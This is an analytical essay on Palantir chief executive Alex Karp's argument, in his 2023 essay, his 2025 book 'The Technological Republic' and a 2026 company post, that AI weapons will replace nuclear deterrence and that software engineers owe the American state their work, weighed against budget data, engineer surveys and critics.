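# Alex Karp, Palantir and "The Technological Republic": the case for building AI weapons for the American state

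## Karp, Palantir and the book

Alex Karp is the co-founder and chief executive of Palantir Technologies, an American company that sells data-analysis software to armies, intelligence agencies and businesses. Since 2023 he has argued in public that AI weapons will replace nuclear weapons as the basis of military deterrence, and that Silicon Valley's engineers owe the United States their help in building them. He first made the case in a newspaper essay, then in a 2025 book, *The Technological Republic*, written with his colleague Nicholas Zamiska. In April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of the book on the social network X.

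Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than they would gain. An AI weapon is a weapon that depends on AI to work, or AI software that finds and selects a weapon's targets. Examples include a swarm of drones that steer themselves and a program that ranks possible targets on an officer's screen. "Autonomous weapon" is a narrower term for a weapon that can select and attack a target without a further human decision. The targeting program is not autonomous in this sense as long as the officer still decides. This distinction matters for Karp because the AI weapons in the book are mainly drone swarms and robots, while his company sells software.

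### The authors and their company

Karp studied at Haverford College and Stanford Law School, then earned a doctorate in social theory at Goethe University in Frankfurt. He says he has spent most of his adult life in Germany (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’*). His training shows in the book, which has an epigraph from Goethe in German and cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in its first chapter on why governments lose legitimacy. Karp calls himself a Democrat, though he has said he would disown the party if its progressive wing took it over.

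Zamiska is a lawyer with two Yale degrees. He is Palantir's head of corporate affairs and legal counsel to the office of the chief executive, and sits on the board of the company's foundation for defense policy. The book is therefore by two Palantir executives, and they do not hide the connection. In the preface, Karp and Zamiska describe Palantir's work as the action and the book as a first attempt at the theory.

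Karp, the investor Peter Thiel and others founded Palantir in 2003 and took its name from the seeing-stones in *The Lord of the Rings*. In the years after the September 11 attacks, the company first wrote counterterrorism software for American intelligence agencies. It later found that large businesses had similar trouble with their data, and began selling to them too.

### What the software does

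Large organizations keep their records in many separate systems, often built in-house, that do not work together. Marc Andrusko of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, quoted in Fortune (2026), said Palantir offers such customers a small team that connects the systems and leaves behind a working platform within months.

Palantir's *Form 10-K* for 2025, its annual report to US regulators, describes four main products. Foundry is the general platform for joining and analyzing data. Gotham serves defense and intelligence agencies. The Artificial Intelligence Platform, or AIP, connects large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to a customer's data. Apollo installs and updates the other three, whether they run in the cloud, on the customer's own servers or on equipment in rough conditions. The products center on what Palantir calls the Ontology, which links raw records to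 the real things they describe and includes the calculations people run on those things and the actions people can take.

Karp (2023), an essay for *The New York Times*, highlights three military uses: target selection, mission planning and satellite reconnaissance. A hypothetical example shows how Palantir's products could serve them, beginning with reconnaissance. Suppose an army keeps satellite images, intercepted radio messages, patrol reports and the positions of its own units in four separate systems. Engineers first connect all four to the platform. The data remain the army's; Palantir says that it does not collect or sell data, and that its software works on what the customer already has. The Ontology then links the records to objects, so that a shape in Tuesday's satellite image, a radio message from the same map square and a patrol's sighting become evidence about one vehicle.

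Next, models process the objects. One might pick out vehicles in each new image, and another might rank them by how much they threaten the army's own troops. Through AIP, an analyst can ask a language model a question in plain words, and the model can look up the objects or start another calculation. The analyst passes the resulting short list of possible targets to the operations staff, who plan the mission in the same system, with their own units on the same map. The annual report presents this hand-off as a selling point because analysts and operators share one picture of the battlefield.

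Palantir also builds limits on use into its products. Access rules stay attached to the data, so someone who isn't allowed to read a radio message can't read it in a colleague's analysis either. The platforms keep logs for auditors, and customers can add checkpoints where a person must review the AI's output. Palantir also lists among its principles that decisions affecting people's freedom "cannot be left solely to computers". By the company's own description, its targeting software is an AI weapon subject to human decision, not an autonomous weapon. Karp is nonetheless blunt about the purpose, writing in 2023 that software has to help eliminate an enemy before defense and intelligence agencies will see value in it.

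Palantir does not train its own large language models. The Information noted in its coverage of the company's 2026 results that Palantir earns its money from software that sits on top of other companies' AI. Customers can plug in commercial models or open ones that anyone may download. Karp and Zamiska worry that the builders of the best models may refuse to let armed forces use them, and their own company needs that access.

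Palantir's government customers extend well beyond armies. According to DW's *Palantir* (2026), users of Gotham or versions of it include the CIA and several German state police forces, and the Netherlands and Greece, among other countries, used Foundry to track the spread of COVID-19. Palantir's work in the United States includes Project Maven, the Pentagon program that applies AI to surveillance imagery, and software for immigration enforcement.

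### Where the money comes from

Palantir had revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025 and ended the year with 954 customers. According to its annual report, 54% of the revenue came from the government segment and 46% from the commercial one, and customers in the United States accounted for 74% of the total. The twenty largest customers paid an average of $93.9 million each, together about two-fifths of revenue.

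Palantir's revenue has since shifted toward business customers. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $2.3 billion, 96% more than a year earlier, and the company forecast about $8.53 billion for the full year (Gerut, *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*, 2026). American businesses paid Palantir $984 million in the quarter, exceeding the US government's $953 million for the first time. Commercial revenue worldwide was $1.168 billion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (*Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会*, 2026), so governments provided just under half of the total. The US share of revenue has grown to 84%, according to 6ix's transcript of the company's call with investors (*Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

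Karp argues for closer ties between the software industry and the state while running a company that gets about half its income from governments. He acknowledged this interest in the 2023 essay, writing that Palantir "has a stake in this debate" and that its interests and the country's are "fundamentally aligned".

### The essay, the book and the post

*The New York Times* published the essay on July 25, 2023, under the title "Our Oppenheimer Moment: The Creation of A.I. Weapons". The timing explains much of its content. OpenAI's GPT-4 had come out that spring, more than 33,000 people had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI, and a few days earlier seven AI companies had promised the White House that they would manage the risks of their products. Karp opens with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs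 for the Manhattan Project, the secret American program of the Second World War. He writes that computing has reached a similar crossroads, where people must choose whether to continue with a technology whose power they do not yet understand.

Karp argues that development should continue. He grants that the fears are "not unjustified" and that joining weapons to increasingly autonomous software brings risks. He asks for technical barriers and regulation to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to electrical grids, defense networks or air traffic control, and he wants the machine to remain subordinate to the people who made it. But he calls a halt misguided because America's adversaries would not join it. He writes that free societies need hard power, the ability to coerce by force or the threat of it, as well as moral appeal, and that "hard power in this century will be built on software."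 He tells engineers who will write advertising algorithms but not software for the Marines that they owe a debt to the country that made their fortunes possible. He closes the essay with the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to look into an atomic weapon, and asks for equally swift action on AI.

*The Technological Republic*, subtitled *Hard Power, Soft Belief, and the Future of the West*, appeared in February 2025 and became a bestseller in the United States and Britain. "Soft belief" refers to the shared convictions and national identity that, the book argues, hard power needs behind it. A country with the engineers and money to build a weapon may still fail to build it if the engineers no longer see the country's defense as their responsibility.

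The book has eighteen chapters in four parts:

- Part I, "The Software Century", carries the argument about weapons. The authors want the Defense Department to change from an institution designed for conventional wars into one that can design, build and buy AI weapons. The last chapter of the part has the title "End of the Atomic Age".
- Part II, "The Hollowing Out of the American Mind", is about soft belief and how, as the authors see it, America lost it. They hold that critics in the 1960s and 1970s rightly began to take apart an old system of privilege but put no common identity in its place, and that the market filled the gap. Silicon Valley's retreat from military work is one result.
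- Part III, "The Engineering Mindset", describes how Palantir and other technology companies organize themselves. The material is unexpected for a book on national defense: swarms of honeybees, flocks of starlings, improvisational theater and Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity.
- Part IV, "Rebuilding the Technological Republic", turns to the repair that its title promises. Its chapters have titles such as "Piety and Its Price" and "The Next Thousand Years". The preface sets the goal, a national project that would settle what the country is, what its values are and what it stands for.

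Part I fills only about a quarter of the pages. Most of the book is about culture, belief and how companies are run, which may surprise readers who know Karp only as an advocate of AI weapons.

On April 18, 2026, Palantir posted a summary of the book in 22 short points on its official account, putting the views of two executives under the company's name. Several points restate the argument about AI. According to one, "the atomic age is ending" and a new kind of deterrence based on AI will follow. According to another, someone will build AI weapons, and the only questions are who and for what purpose. Karp's position on this subject has hardly changed in three years, and the remark that adversaries will not pause for "theatrical debates" is repeated word for word from the 2023 essay.

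Much of the post is not about AI. It proposes that the United States, which ended conscription in 1973, consider giving up its all-volunteer military so that everyone shares the risk of the next war. It says the "postwar neutering of Germany and Japan must be undone", arguing that Germany's weakness is doing Europe serious harm and that Japanese pacifism could shift the balance of power in Asia. It says that public servants should get competitive pay, that Silicon Valley should help fight violent crime, and that people should pause to reflect rather than celebrate when an enemy is beaten. It warns against looking to politics to nourish the soul. It also rejects what it calls a "vacant and hollow pluralism" and describes some cultures as "middling, and worse, regressive and harmful". That last point drew the most scrutiny, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

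By April 22 the post had 32 million views. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so the number of people who read all 22 points is surely much smaller, but few corporate statements on military policy spread nearly as widely. The post also drew a lot of criticism.

### The argument in three steps

Without the bees and the public-sector pay, the essay, the book and the post share one line of reasoning:

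1. AI weapons will be the next deterrent. For most of the last eighty years the fear of nuclear retaliation did much to keep the great powers from attacking one another. Karp expects that role to pass to AI, and holds that a country whose rivals have better AI weapons will lose the power to deter them. Since the rivals will build such weapons in any case, restraint by the United States would only hand them the lead.
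2. Engineers have a duty to build these weapons. The first step, if true, shows that the country needs the weapons. It does not show that any particular programmer must work on them. For that the authors add a premise about debt: the American state paid for the early research and still provides the protection under which the software industry grew rich, so the industry's engineers have an obligation to take part in the nation's defense. Soft belief comes in here, because people who feel no tie to a country are unlikely to feel that they owe it anything.
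3. The state and the software industry should work as partners. In the authors' account neither can do the job alone. The government has largely withdrawn from the kind of large-scale research that produced the atomic bomb and the internet, and the talent and the most capable AI now sit in private companies. The companies, for their part, have spent that talent on advertising, shopping and social media. Karp and Zamiska therefore call for a "union of the state and the software industry", and for the most advanced military AI they propose a new Manhattan Project.

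## The claim that AI weapons will replace the atomic bomb as a deterrent

Karp takes his theory of deterrence from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who in the 1960s described war as a form of bargaining. In Schelling's view, a weapon has much of its effect before anyone fires it. If a state can hurt its opponent badly, and the opponent believes that it would, the opponent has a reason to negotiate or not to attack. Karp quotes Schelling's remark that violence has to be anticipated to coerce, and concludes that a durable peace often requires a credible threat of war. In an excerpt from the book, published in Semafor, he and Zamiska complain that people who feel sure they are morally right tend to skip the question of who is stronger.

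Karp and Zamiska write in an excerpt for The Free Press, an American news site, that the atomic age is coming to a close and that AI will drive the decisive wars of the future. They expect aircraft carriers and fighter jets to become accessories to software, and they say swarms of drones will soon be able to find and kill an enemy at a fraction of the cost of conventional weapons. They argue that America's adversaries will develop the software for this "whether or not we do". The United States and its allies should therefore, in their view, start a new Manhattan Project at once and keep "exclusive control" of the most sophisticated battlefield AI. According to a reviewer in Review of Democracy's *America’s Discontent with Democracy* (2025), Karp and Zamiska expect these systems to deter war between great powers more than nuclear weapons do.

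In the excerpt, Karp and Zamiska simply assert that the atomic age is ending. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of next year's defense bill, still lists funding for "strategic force modernization", meaning the missiles, bombers and submarines that carry nuclear weapons.

It is easier to defend the weaker claim that AI weapons would fill a gap below the nuclear deterrent without replacing it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that threats to use nuclear weapons lacked credibility because they carried such a risk of Armageddon. A rival may doubt that an American president would risk New York over a distant island, but find it quite believable that the president would send ten thousand drones. Filling that gap could still justify building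 AI weapons, though it would not end the atomic age. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, thinks the gap already exists. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, quotes him as saying that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China.

### Oppenheimer and the letter to Roosevelt

Karp's 2023 essay also draws on the history of the atomic bomb. He quotes Oppenheimer telling a government panel that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead, and argue about what to do with it after it works. He includes Oppenheimer's regret too, quoting his remark in a 1947 lecture that the physicists had "known sin". He concludes that a country can face a choice about a technology it does not yet understand, and that refusing to build it is also a choice with consequences.

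Karp leaves out Oppenheimer's own answer to that choice. After the war, Oppenheimer wanted the United States to work with its greatest adversaries to control the dangerous side of nuclear technology. In Scientific American's *Oppenheimer Offers Us a Fresh Warning of AI's Danger*, an American legislator draws the opposite lesson to Karp's, arguing that officials ignored Oppenheimer's warning and started an arms race, and should not do so again with AI. That account also leaves out that the United States proposed international control in 1946 and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

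The letter that Einstein and Leo Szilard sent to Roosevelt is a precedent for the speed Karp wants, and for the "permanent contact" between government and scientists that he hopes to revive. The two men feared that Germany would get the bomb first, but Germany had abandoned its effort by the time the Manhattan Project gathered momentum, according to Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*. The American program therefore ran for years on a belief about a rival that was no longer true, and Karp's "They will proceed" is the same kind of belief. In his defense, nobody in Washington could have known in 1939 that Germany would give up, and the Soviet Union, which few had been worrying about, tested a bomb ten years later. Szilard later drafted a petition against using the bomb on Japan, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from the project on ethical grounds.

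Karp asks for guardrails on AI, admits that even the people who build language models do not know how or why they work, and cites a prediction in *Time* that a too-powerful AI would kill everyone on Earth. He still argues that fear of a sharp tool being turned against its maker is no reason not to make it. His guardrails apply to programs that connect *themselves* to other systems, so officers could still connect a targeting program on purpose. The guardrails would also bind only the countries that adopt them, and he has just argued that rivals will not wait.

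### The budget figures

Karp and Zamiska's only evidence that America is neglecting AI is the Defense Department's 2024 request of $1.8 billion for AI, which was 0.2% of the proposed $886 billion defense budget.

The division is right, and the share is about 0.2% whether the total is $886 billion or the Pentagon's own request of $842 billion. The larger figure includes defense spending outside the Pentagon, such as nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy. The smaller one comes from DefenseScoop's *Pentagon requesting more than $3B for AI, JADC2*, which the excerpt links to.

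The $1.8 billion numerator is the weak part of this ratio. It leaves out $1.4 billion for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, an effort to connect the military's sensors, weapons and networks, which is close to what Karp means by a software century. A year later the Pentagon asked for $1.8 billion again, and when DefenseScoop (2024) asked which programs the figure covered, officials could not immediately list them. Deltek's *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* (2024) found $21 billion in AI-related programs in the research and procurement accounts for 2025, little changed from 2024. That is nearly twelve times the official figure, or about 2.5% of the Pentagon's 2024 request. It probably overstates spending on AI proper, since a program can involve AI without being mostly about it. The official figure had also doubled in the two years to 2024.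 Roll Call (2024) gives $874 million for 2022 and $1.1 billion for 2023.

The Pentagon's plans have since changed a great deal. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $1.5 trillion for defense, including $53.6 billion (3.6%) for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The year before, it had sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. The $53.6 billion isn't comparable with the $1.8 billion, because it covers aircraft and supply as well as software, and a drone flown remotely by a human pilot is not an AI weapon.

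The money is also uncertain. Most of it would go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office that received $225.9 million in 2026. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) explains that only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion requested for the group was in the regular budget. The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. By June, senators in charge of spending doubted that such a bill would come (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). The Pentagon responded that it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect the drones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). This was a clear sign that officials had come to share Karp's view.

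The Senate Appropriations Committee has since included nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests, across all kinds of programs, in its regular 2027 bill. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists drones among the areas that need extra money and says that one-time funding will not be enough.

Money may not have been the main obstacle. In 2023, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field vast numbers of cheap drones against China. Defense One (2026) describes the program as struggling by 2025 because it lacked both consistent funding and a permanent place in the bureaucracy. The new group absorbed it late that year.

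### Two states, as an illustration

Karp's argument depends mostly on his claim that adversaries will proceed, as a made-up example shows. Two states each decide whether to build AI weapons or hold back. The numbers are one state's payoffs, and higher is better. The rival faces the same choice with the same payoffs.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 3 | 1 |
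| **We build** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival holds back, building gives us 4 instead of 3. If the rival builds, building gives us 2 instead of 1. Building is better in both cases, and the rival reasons the same way, so both build and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is close to Karp's picture of the world.

Now suppose that racing is dangerous in itself, because hurried software fails or a false alarm sets off a war. A state that builds alone still gains an advantage but also bears some of the danger, so its payoff falls from 4 to 2.5, while the other payoffs stay the same. Holding back is now the best answer to a rival who holds back (3 against 2.5), and building is still the best answer to a rival who builds (2 against 1). Mutual restraint becomes stable, as long as each side can check on the other. With these numbers, a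 state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so, and verification could give it that confidence.

If the rival will build AI weapons regardless of what we do, only the right-hand column applies, and building is the better choice there under either set of numbers. To answer Karp, a critic therefore has to show that the rival's choice depends on ours and that each side could see what the other was doing, not just that an arms race is dangerous.

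But the same assumption is a problem for the new Manhattan Project, because if a rival builds AI weapons regardless, nobody has exclusive control of them. Karp and Zamiska can point to the word "sophisticated" and reply that the rival will have AI weapons but America will have better ones. This is coherent, but it describes a permanent race to stay ahead, which is much harder to finish than a race for a monopoly.

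### Exclusive control and miracle weapons

William Hartung works at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for a more restrained American foreign policy. In *At This Point, Silicon Valley Militarists Aren't Just Greedy* (2025), he says that Karp skips the question of how the United States would keep exclusive control. He compares the idea to the belief after 1945 that America could keep its nuclear advantage for good. China has the money and the engineers to compete.

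Ferguson compares the present with the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. His example is Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is unusually good at finding security holes in software. Anthropic estimated that others would match it within 6 to 18 months, compared with four years for the atomic monopoly. A lead this short could still be useful in a crisis, but it also gives the side that is behind a reason to act early. Ferguson worries that China might move to control Taiwan, where factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, before the American advantage becomes permanent. He endorsed Karp's book as "a stirring manifesto", but he concludes that the United States and China need arms control for AI.

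Hartung's other main objection is that Americans have put their faith in miracle weapons before, including the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam, Reagan's shield against nuclear missiles, and the networked precision warfare that followed the Gulf War. Either the technology did not work as advertised, the enemy found a cheap countermeasure, or other factors, such as morale or local knowledge, decided the war. He expects the same of AI, and adds that very complex software may fail catastrophically in real combat.

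## The claim that engineers owe the state their work

Farmers and nurses live under the protection of the American armed forces as much as programmers do, and nobody tells them to write targeting software. Karp and Zamiska need a reason that applies to engineers in particular, and they find one in the history of the industry. The technology sector, Karp and Zamiska write in their first chapter, has an "affirmative obligation to support the state that made its rise possible". Laid out in full, the argument runs:

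1. Public money and the protection of the American state made Silicon Valley possible.
2. People who owe their success to a state owe it support in return.
3. The support that the state most needs from engineers now is military software.
4. So engineers should help to write it.

### Silicon Valley's military past

The first premise is the strongest. During the Second World War, the engineer Vannevar Bush ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which directed American science toward the war effort. In November 1944, Roosevelt wrote to Bush that the country could use the lessons of this "unique experiment" in peacetime. In the same decade, the federal government began to support research that led to new drugs, rockets, satellites and the forerunners of AI.

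Some of this work took place in what is now Silicon Valley. Fairchild Camera and Instrument, which had its semiconductor division in Mountain View, built reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites from the late 1950s. For a time after the war, factories in Santa Clara County produced all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles. Lockheed, Westinghouse and other companies employed thousands of people on weapons work in the area into the 1990s. The Air Force also supported the psychologist Joseph Licklider's 1960 paper on cooperation between people and computers. In 1962 he joined the agency that became DARPA, which developed the precursors of the internet.

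It is less clear that engineers owe the state a debt for all this. *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls the old relationship mutually beneficial, since the Pentagon's research money produced both military and commercial advances. The Navy, for example, got the missiles it paid for. Licklider is a better example for Karp, because the public took a risk on research with no obvious buyer and later founders kept most of the profit.

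### What would pay the debt

The second premise resembles the principle of fair play in philosophy. H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe a share of its burdens. Robert Nozick replied in 1974 that people can't place you under an obligation by giving you benefits you never asked for. If your neighbors take turns running a public address system and you enjoy the music, you don't owe them a day at the microphone. Karp could answer that founders sought out public research, patents and the protection of American courts. That answer works for founders, but less well for a 25-year-old programmer who received a salary in exchange for work.

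Suppose such a programmer, who works at a photo-sharing company, accepts the debt anyway and pays her taxes in full. Those taxes already help buy missiles, and the state asks nothing more of a dentist with the same income. Karp and Zamiska seem to think that money is not enough. In the passage on conscription that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, they complain that political elites have "enlisted others to fight their wars abroad". They could add that the Pentagon cannot easily buy the skill it needs because, as RAND's *Comparing the Organizational Cultures of the Department of Defense and Silicon Valley* points out, most AI talent works at companies that earn their money elsewhere.

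But if programmers have a duty to help because few others can, like a doctor who comes across a road accident, then the duty doesn't depend on any debt to the state for funding the early internet. A military draft is also a poor model for what Karp wants, because elected legislators pass it into law, it usually makes some allowance for conscientious objectors, and nobody can satisfy it by taking a well-paid job at a company with shareholders.

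Now suppose she leaves to work on cancer drugs or the electricity grid. By the book's own history, this should count toward what she owes. Roosevelt's letter was partly about public health, and Karp and Zamiska list medical breakthroughs and education reform next to military advances among the things that "would have to wait" while Silicon Valley built food-delivery apps. This complaint about wasted talent has persuaded a number of readers. Robbins, in *The Technological Republic (Review)*, calls the book "bracing" and recalls watching investors applaud an app for skipping the beer line at a stadium. But the complaint is no objection to working on cancer drugs. Karp needs the third premise to show that engineers should build weapons in particular, and that premise depends on his whole case about deterrence. A reader who doubts that case can accept that engineers owe the state their work and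 still think they can meet the obligation through medical research.

Aaron Voloj Dessauer, a law professor who reviewed the book favorably for Review of Democracy, cites Henry David Thoreau's opposition to the Mexican-American War and asks when refusing to cooperate with the government is itself patriotic. The book does not settle this question. Karp and Zamiska ask whether the world would not be better off if the United States won any war it *had* to enter, which leaves out the wars it could have avoided. The American Conservative's *Battle Hymn of the Technological Republic* (2025) supports cooperation between technology companies and the Pentagon, but faults the book for not discussing the blunders in Iraq and Afghanistan.

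Karp and Zamiska would keep the two questions apart, and say that a Marine who asks for a better rifle should get one while the country argues about the war. An engineer can fairly reply that her software will still be used in wars she can't foresee. But the same uncertainty counts against refusing, because if she withholds a targeting system over her objections to the Iraq war, she also withholds it from the defense of an ally under attack. In practice Karp leaves room for conscience. According to Gordon (2023), in *Palantir’s CEO has a simple message for Silicon Valley workers*, his advice to workers uneasy about military contracts was "Don't work here". If an engineer can escape the duty by choosing another employer, it is closer to an appeal than an obligation.

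### Whether engineers refuse

The appeal assumes that engineers are withholding their work from the state. Karp's *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (2023) gives two examples, the protests at Google in 2018 and at Microsoft in 2019.

Anderson's *Valley Pique* dates the Google employees' letter against Project Maven to April 2018 and counts more than 4,000 signatures. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) places it in the summer and gives a count of over 3,000. The counts probably differ because employees kept signing. Several employees resigned. Google then announced that it would not renew its Project Maven contract, and Palantir later took on the work.

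Karp's description of that contract is less reliable. He calls it work on "a critical system for planning and executing special forces operations". Aiken and colleagues describe an 18-month contract on a pilot program to detect and classify objects in images, and Anderson says it involved analyzing drone footage. Google's employees objected to something much narrower than Karp suggests, although such footage can help soldiers plan a raid.

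Karp quotes the Microsoft employees, who wrote that they "did not sign up to develop weapons", but he does not mention that Microsoft kept the contract, which was to supply the US Army with augmented-reality headsets. Microsoft had also faced protests over its bid for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract, which it won in October 2019. OpenAI is a better example for Karp because it banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024.

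Quillette's *Deprograming Patriotism* (2025), which finds that Karp and Zamiska make a "compelling case", repeats a complaint Peter Thiel made in 2019. Thiel wrote that Google's staff had forced the company out of Maven but did not object when it opened an AI lab in Beijing, although China expects civilian research to be available to its army. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the protesters could have met it by opposing both projects.

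Surveys give a better picture of engineers' views than protests do. Between March and May 2020, Aiken and colleagues emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at American companies and got 160 responses. Of the 140 who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on AI projects funded by the Pentagon, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Respondents preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield ones. Even if they were a random sample, the 38% would have a margin of error of about eight points, and the 4% response rate makes a random sample unlikely. Aiken and colleagues call the results a first step.

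RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, ran a larger survey of 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021. At three large software companies, at least a third were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. Yet nearly 90% of all participants thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies. The discomfort was greatest over autonomous weapons. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, which compares the two surveys, reports that 71% of RAND's respondents were uneasy about AI using lethal force without supervision. RAND's response rate was even lower, at 1.1%.

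Some of the findings do support Karp. ExecutiveGov notes that fewer than 2% of RAND's Silicon Valley respondents had served in the military, compared with almost 20% of engineers at traditional defense contractors. CSET's respondents also had less trust than the general public in the military to develop AI. Karp is right that many engineers are somewhat detached from the military, but most were not refusing to work for it.

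Both surveys predate ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the companies have since become much more willing to do military work. In November 2024, the month Karp and Zamiska dated their preface, Anthropic agreed to offer its models to American defense and intelligence agencies through Palantir. In February 2025, two weeks before the book came out, Google removed the promise not to build AI weapons from its published principles. The American Conservative, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the value of venture deals in defense grew 18-fold in a decade.

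Employees still protest, but many now ask for limits on military use of their companies' technology rather than a complete withdrawal from military work. In 2018 Google's staff wanted the company out of the business of war altogether. In February 2026 hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting the limits Anthropic was defending in its dispute with the Pentagon, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and killing without human oversight.

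### Culture or money

Karp and Zamiska attribute the industry's long absence from military work to a loss of common identity that they date to the 1960s and 1970s. They argue that the educated elite drifted away from the rest of the country. In their account, the best programmers grew up without war or serious social upheaval, and many have never met anyone who served. These programmers also fear that they might lose friends by working for the military, while building another app is safe. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Alex Karp’s Technopolitik* (2025), Karp and Zamiska fault Steve Jobs for having no interest in a national project and treat Google's old motto, "Don't be evil", as the slogan of people afraid to stand for anything.

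The dates don't fit this theory well. *The Technological Republic* says that companies in Silicon Valley were still building weapons in the 1990s, two or three decades after the cultural break. The end of the Cold War is a simpler explanation for the move away from weapons work, though a change in culture may take a generation to reach engineers. The Google protesters are also evidence against the theory. They signed a letter opposing their own employer, and some resigned, so they had both beliefs and the courage to show them, but their beliefs differed from Karp's.

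Gordon LaForge offers a rival explanation in *Where Are the Moonshots?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He argues that technology companies make consumer products because "that's where the money is" and the state stopped paying for anything else. Investors want large returns quickly, so companies build what sells quickly. Between 1956 and 1967, annual federal spending on research and development rose from $5 billion to nearly $15 billion, and the budget of the National Science Foundation grew almost thirtyfold. But since 1981 private industry has spent more on research than the government has. As a share of the economy, government research spending is now a third of what it was in the 1960s, and the federal share of American jobs has fallen from about 1 in 25 to fewer than 1 in 50.

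LaForge explains the shortage of moonshots better than he explains Google's exit from Maven, because in that case Google turned down a paying customer. The two accounts complement each other here. Google lived on advertising, so it could afford to lose a military contract to keep its engineers happy, which Lockheed could not have done. Karp and Zamiska concede part of LaForge's case, writing that the state retreated from research and that its internal dysfunction kept startups out.

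The industry's recent return to defense is some evidence for LaForge, because it began without a revival of shared national belief. The book was still calling for one when money and companies were already moving into defense. The war in Ukraine surely changed some minds too. The two explanations lead to different remedies. Karp and Zamiska want leaders with more conviction, while LaForge wants public investment and stronger agencies. He notes that the administration's 2026 budget proposal would instead shrink the budget of the National Science Foundation by more than half and that of the National Institutes of Health by 37%.

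### Soft belief and pluralism

The soft belief Karp and Zamiska want is a shared vision that goes beyond what their preface calls a "firm and uncontroversial commitment to liberalism". Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, objects that they never say what this vision would contain. Barthold (2025) adds in *A Self-Important, Garbled Vision for the Future* that the United States never had a common religion or a uniform school curriculum to go back to. He thinks the commitment to liberalism is what needs defending, and that Karp and Zamiska take it for granted.

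Whether soft belief can coexist with pluralism, in which people of different faiths and customs share a state on equal terms, depends on what it includes. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the authors' list of the old means of "manufacturing a nation", which includes civic rituals in schools, mandatory national service, religion, a shared language and a free press. People of any faith can perform national service or read a newspaper, but religion can unite a country of many religions only if it becomes very vague.

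Dessauer suggests a version of this claim that leaves plenty of room for disagreement. He borrows the term "enlightened patriotism" from the political theorist Steven Smith, meaning loyalty to a country combined with honesty about its faults, and gives Israel as an example. Tens of thousands of Israelis demonstrated every week in 2023 against their government's plans for the courts, and after the attacks of October 7, 360,000 reservists reported for duty. The example shows that people can oppose their government bitterly and still defend the country, though the comparison has limits because Israel is small, has conscription and had just come under attack.

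Palantir's 2026 post, with its ranking of cultures, is harder to reconcile with pluralism. Its last point ends with the question "inclusion into what?" Critics quoted by DW called the post "techno-fascism", and Karpf (2026) wrote in *Palantir's Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat* that nothing in it would be out of place in a modern version of Mussolini's regime. The duty argument does not depend on the ranking, since a programmer can owe the United States something whatever she thinks of other cultures. The ranking may also hurt recruitment, since 19% of the respondents in CSET's survey who gave their citizenship were not American citizens.

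### Palantir's interest in the argument

Gülen (2026) reports in *Palantir faces criticism after publishing ideological manifesto* that some critics dismiss the book as "corporate sales material". Karpf calls it a recruitment brochure. Hartung (2025) is happy for Americans to unite around a common purpose, but not around "a supposedly more efficient way to build killing machines". Karp had acknowledged Palantir's interest in his 2023 essay, and on a call with investors in February 2025 he said that whatever is good for America will be "very good for Palantir". An article on Common Dreams attributes the reverse to him, that what is good for Palantir is good for America. That does not follow from what he said, and he would need it to show that his company's interest and the public's are the same.

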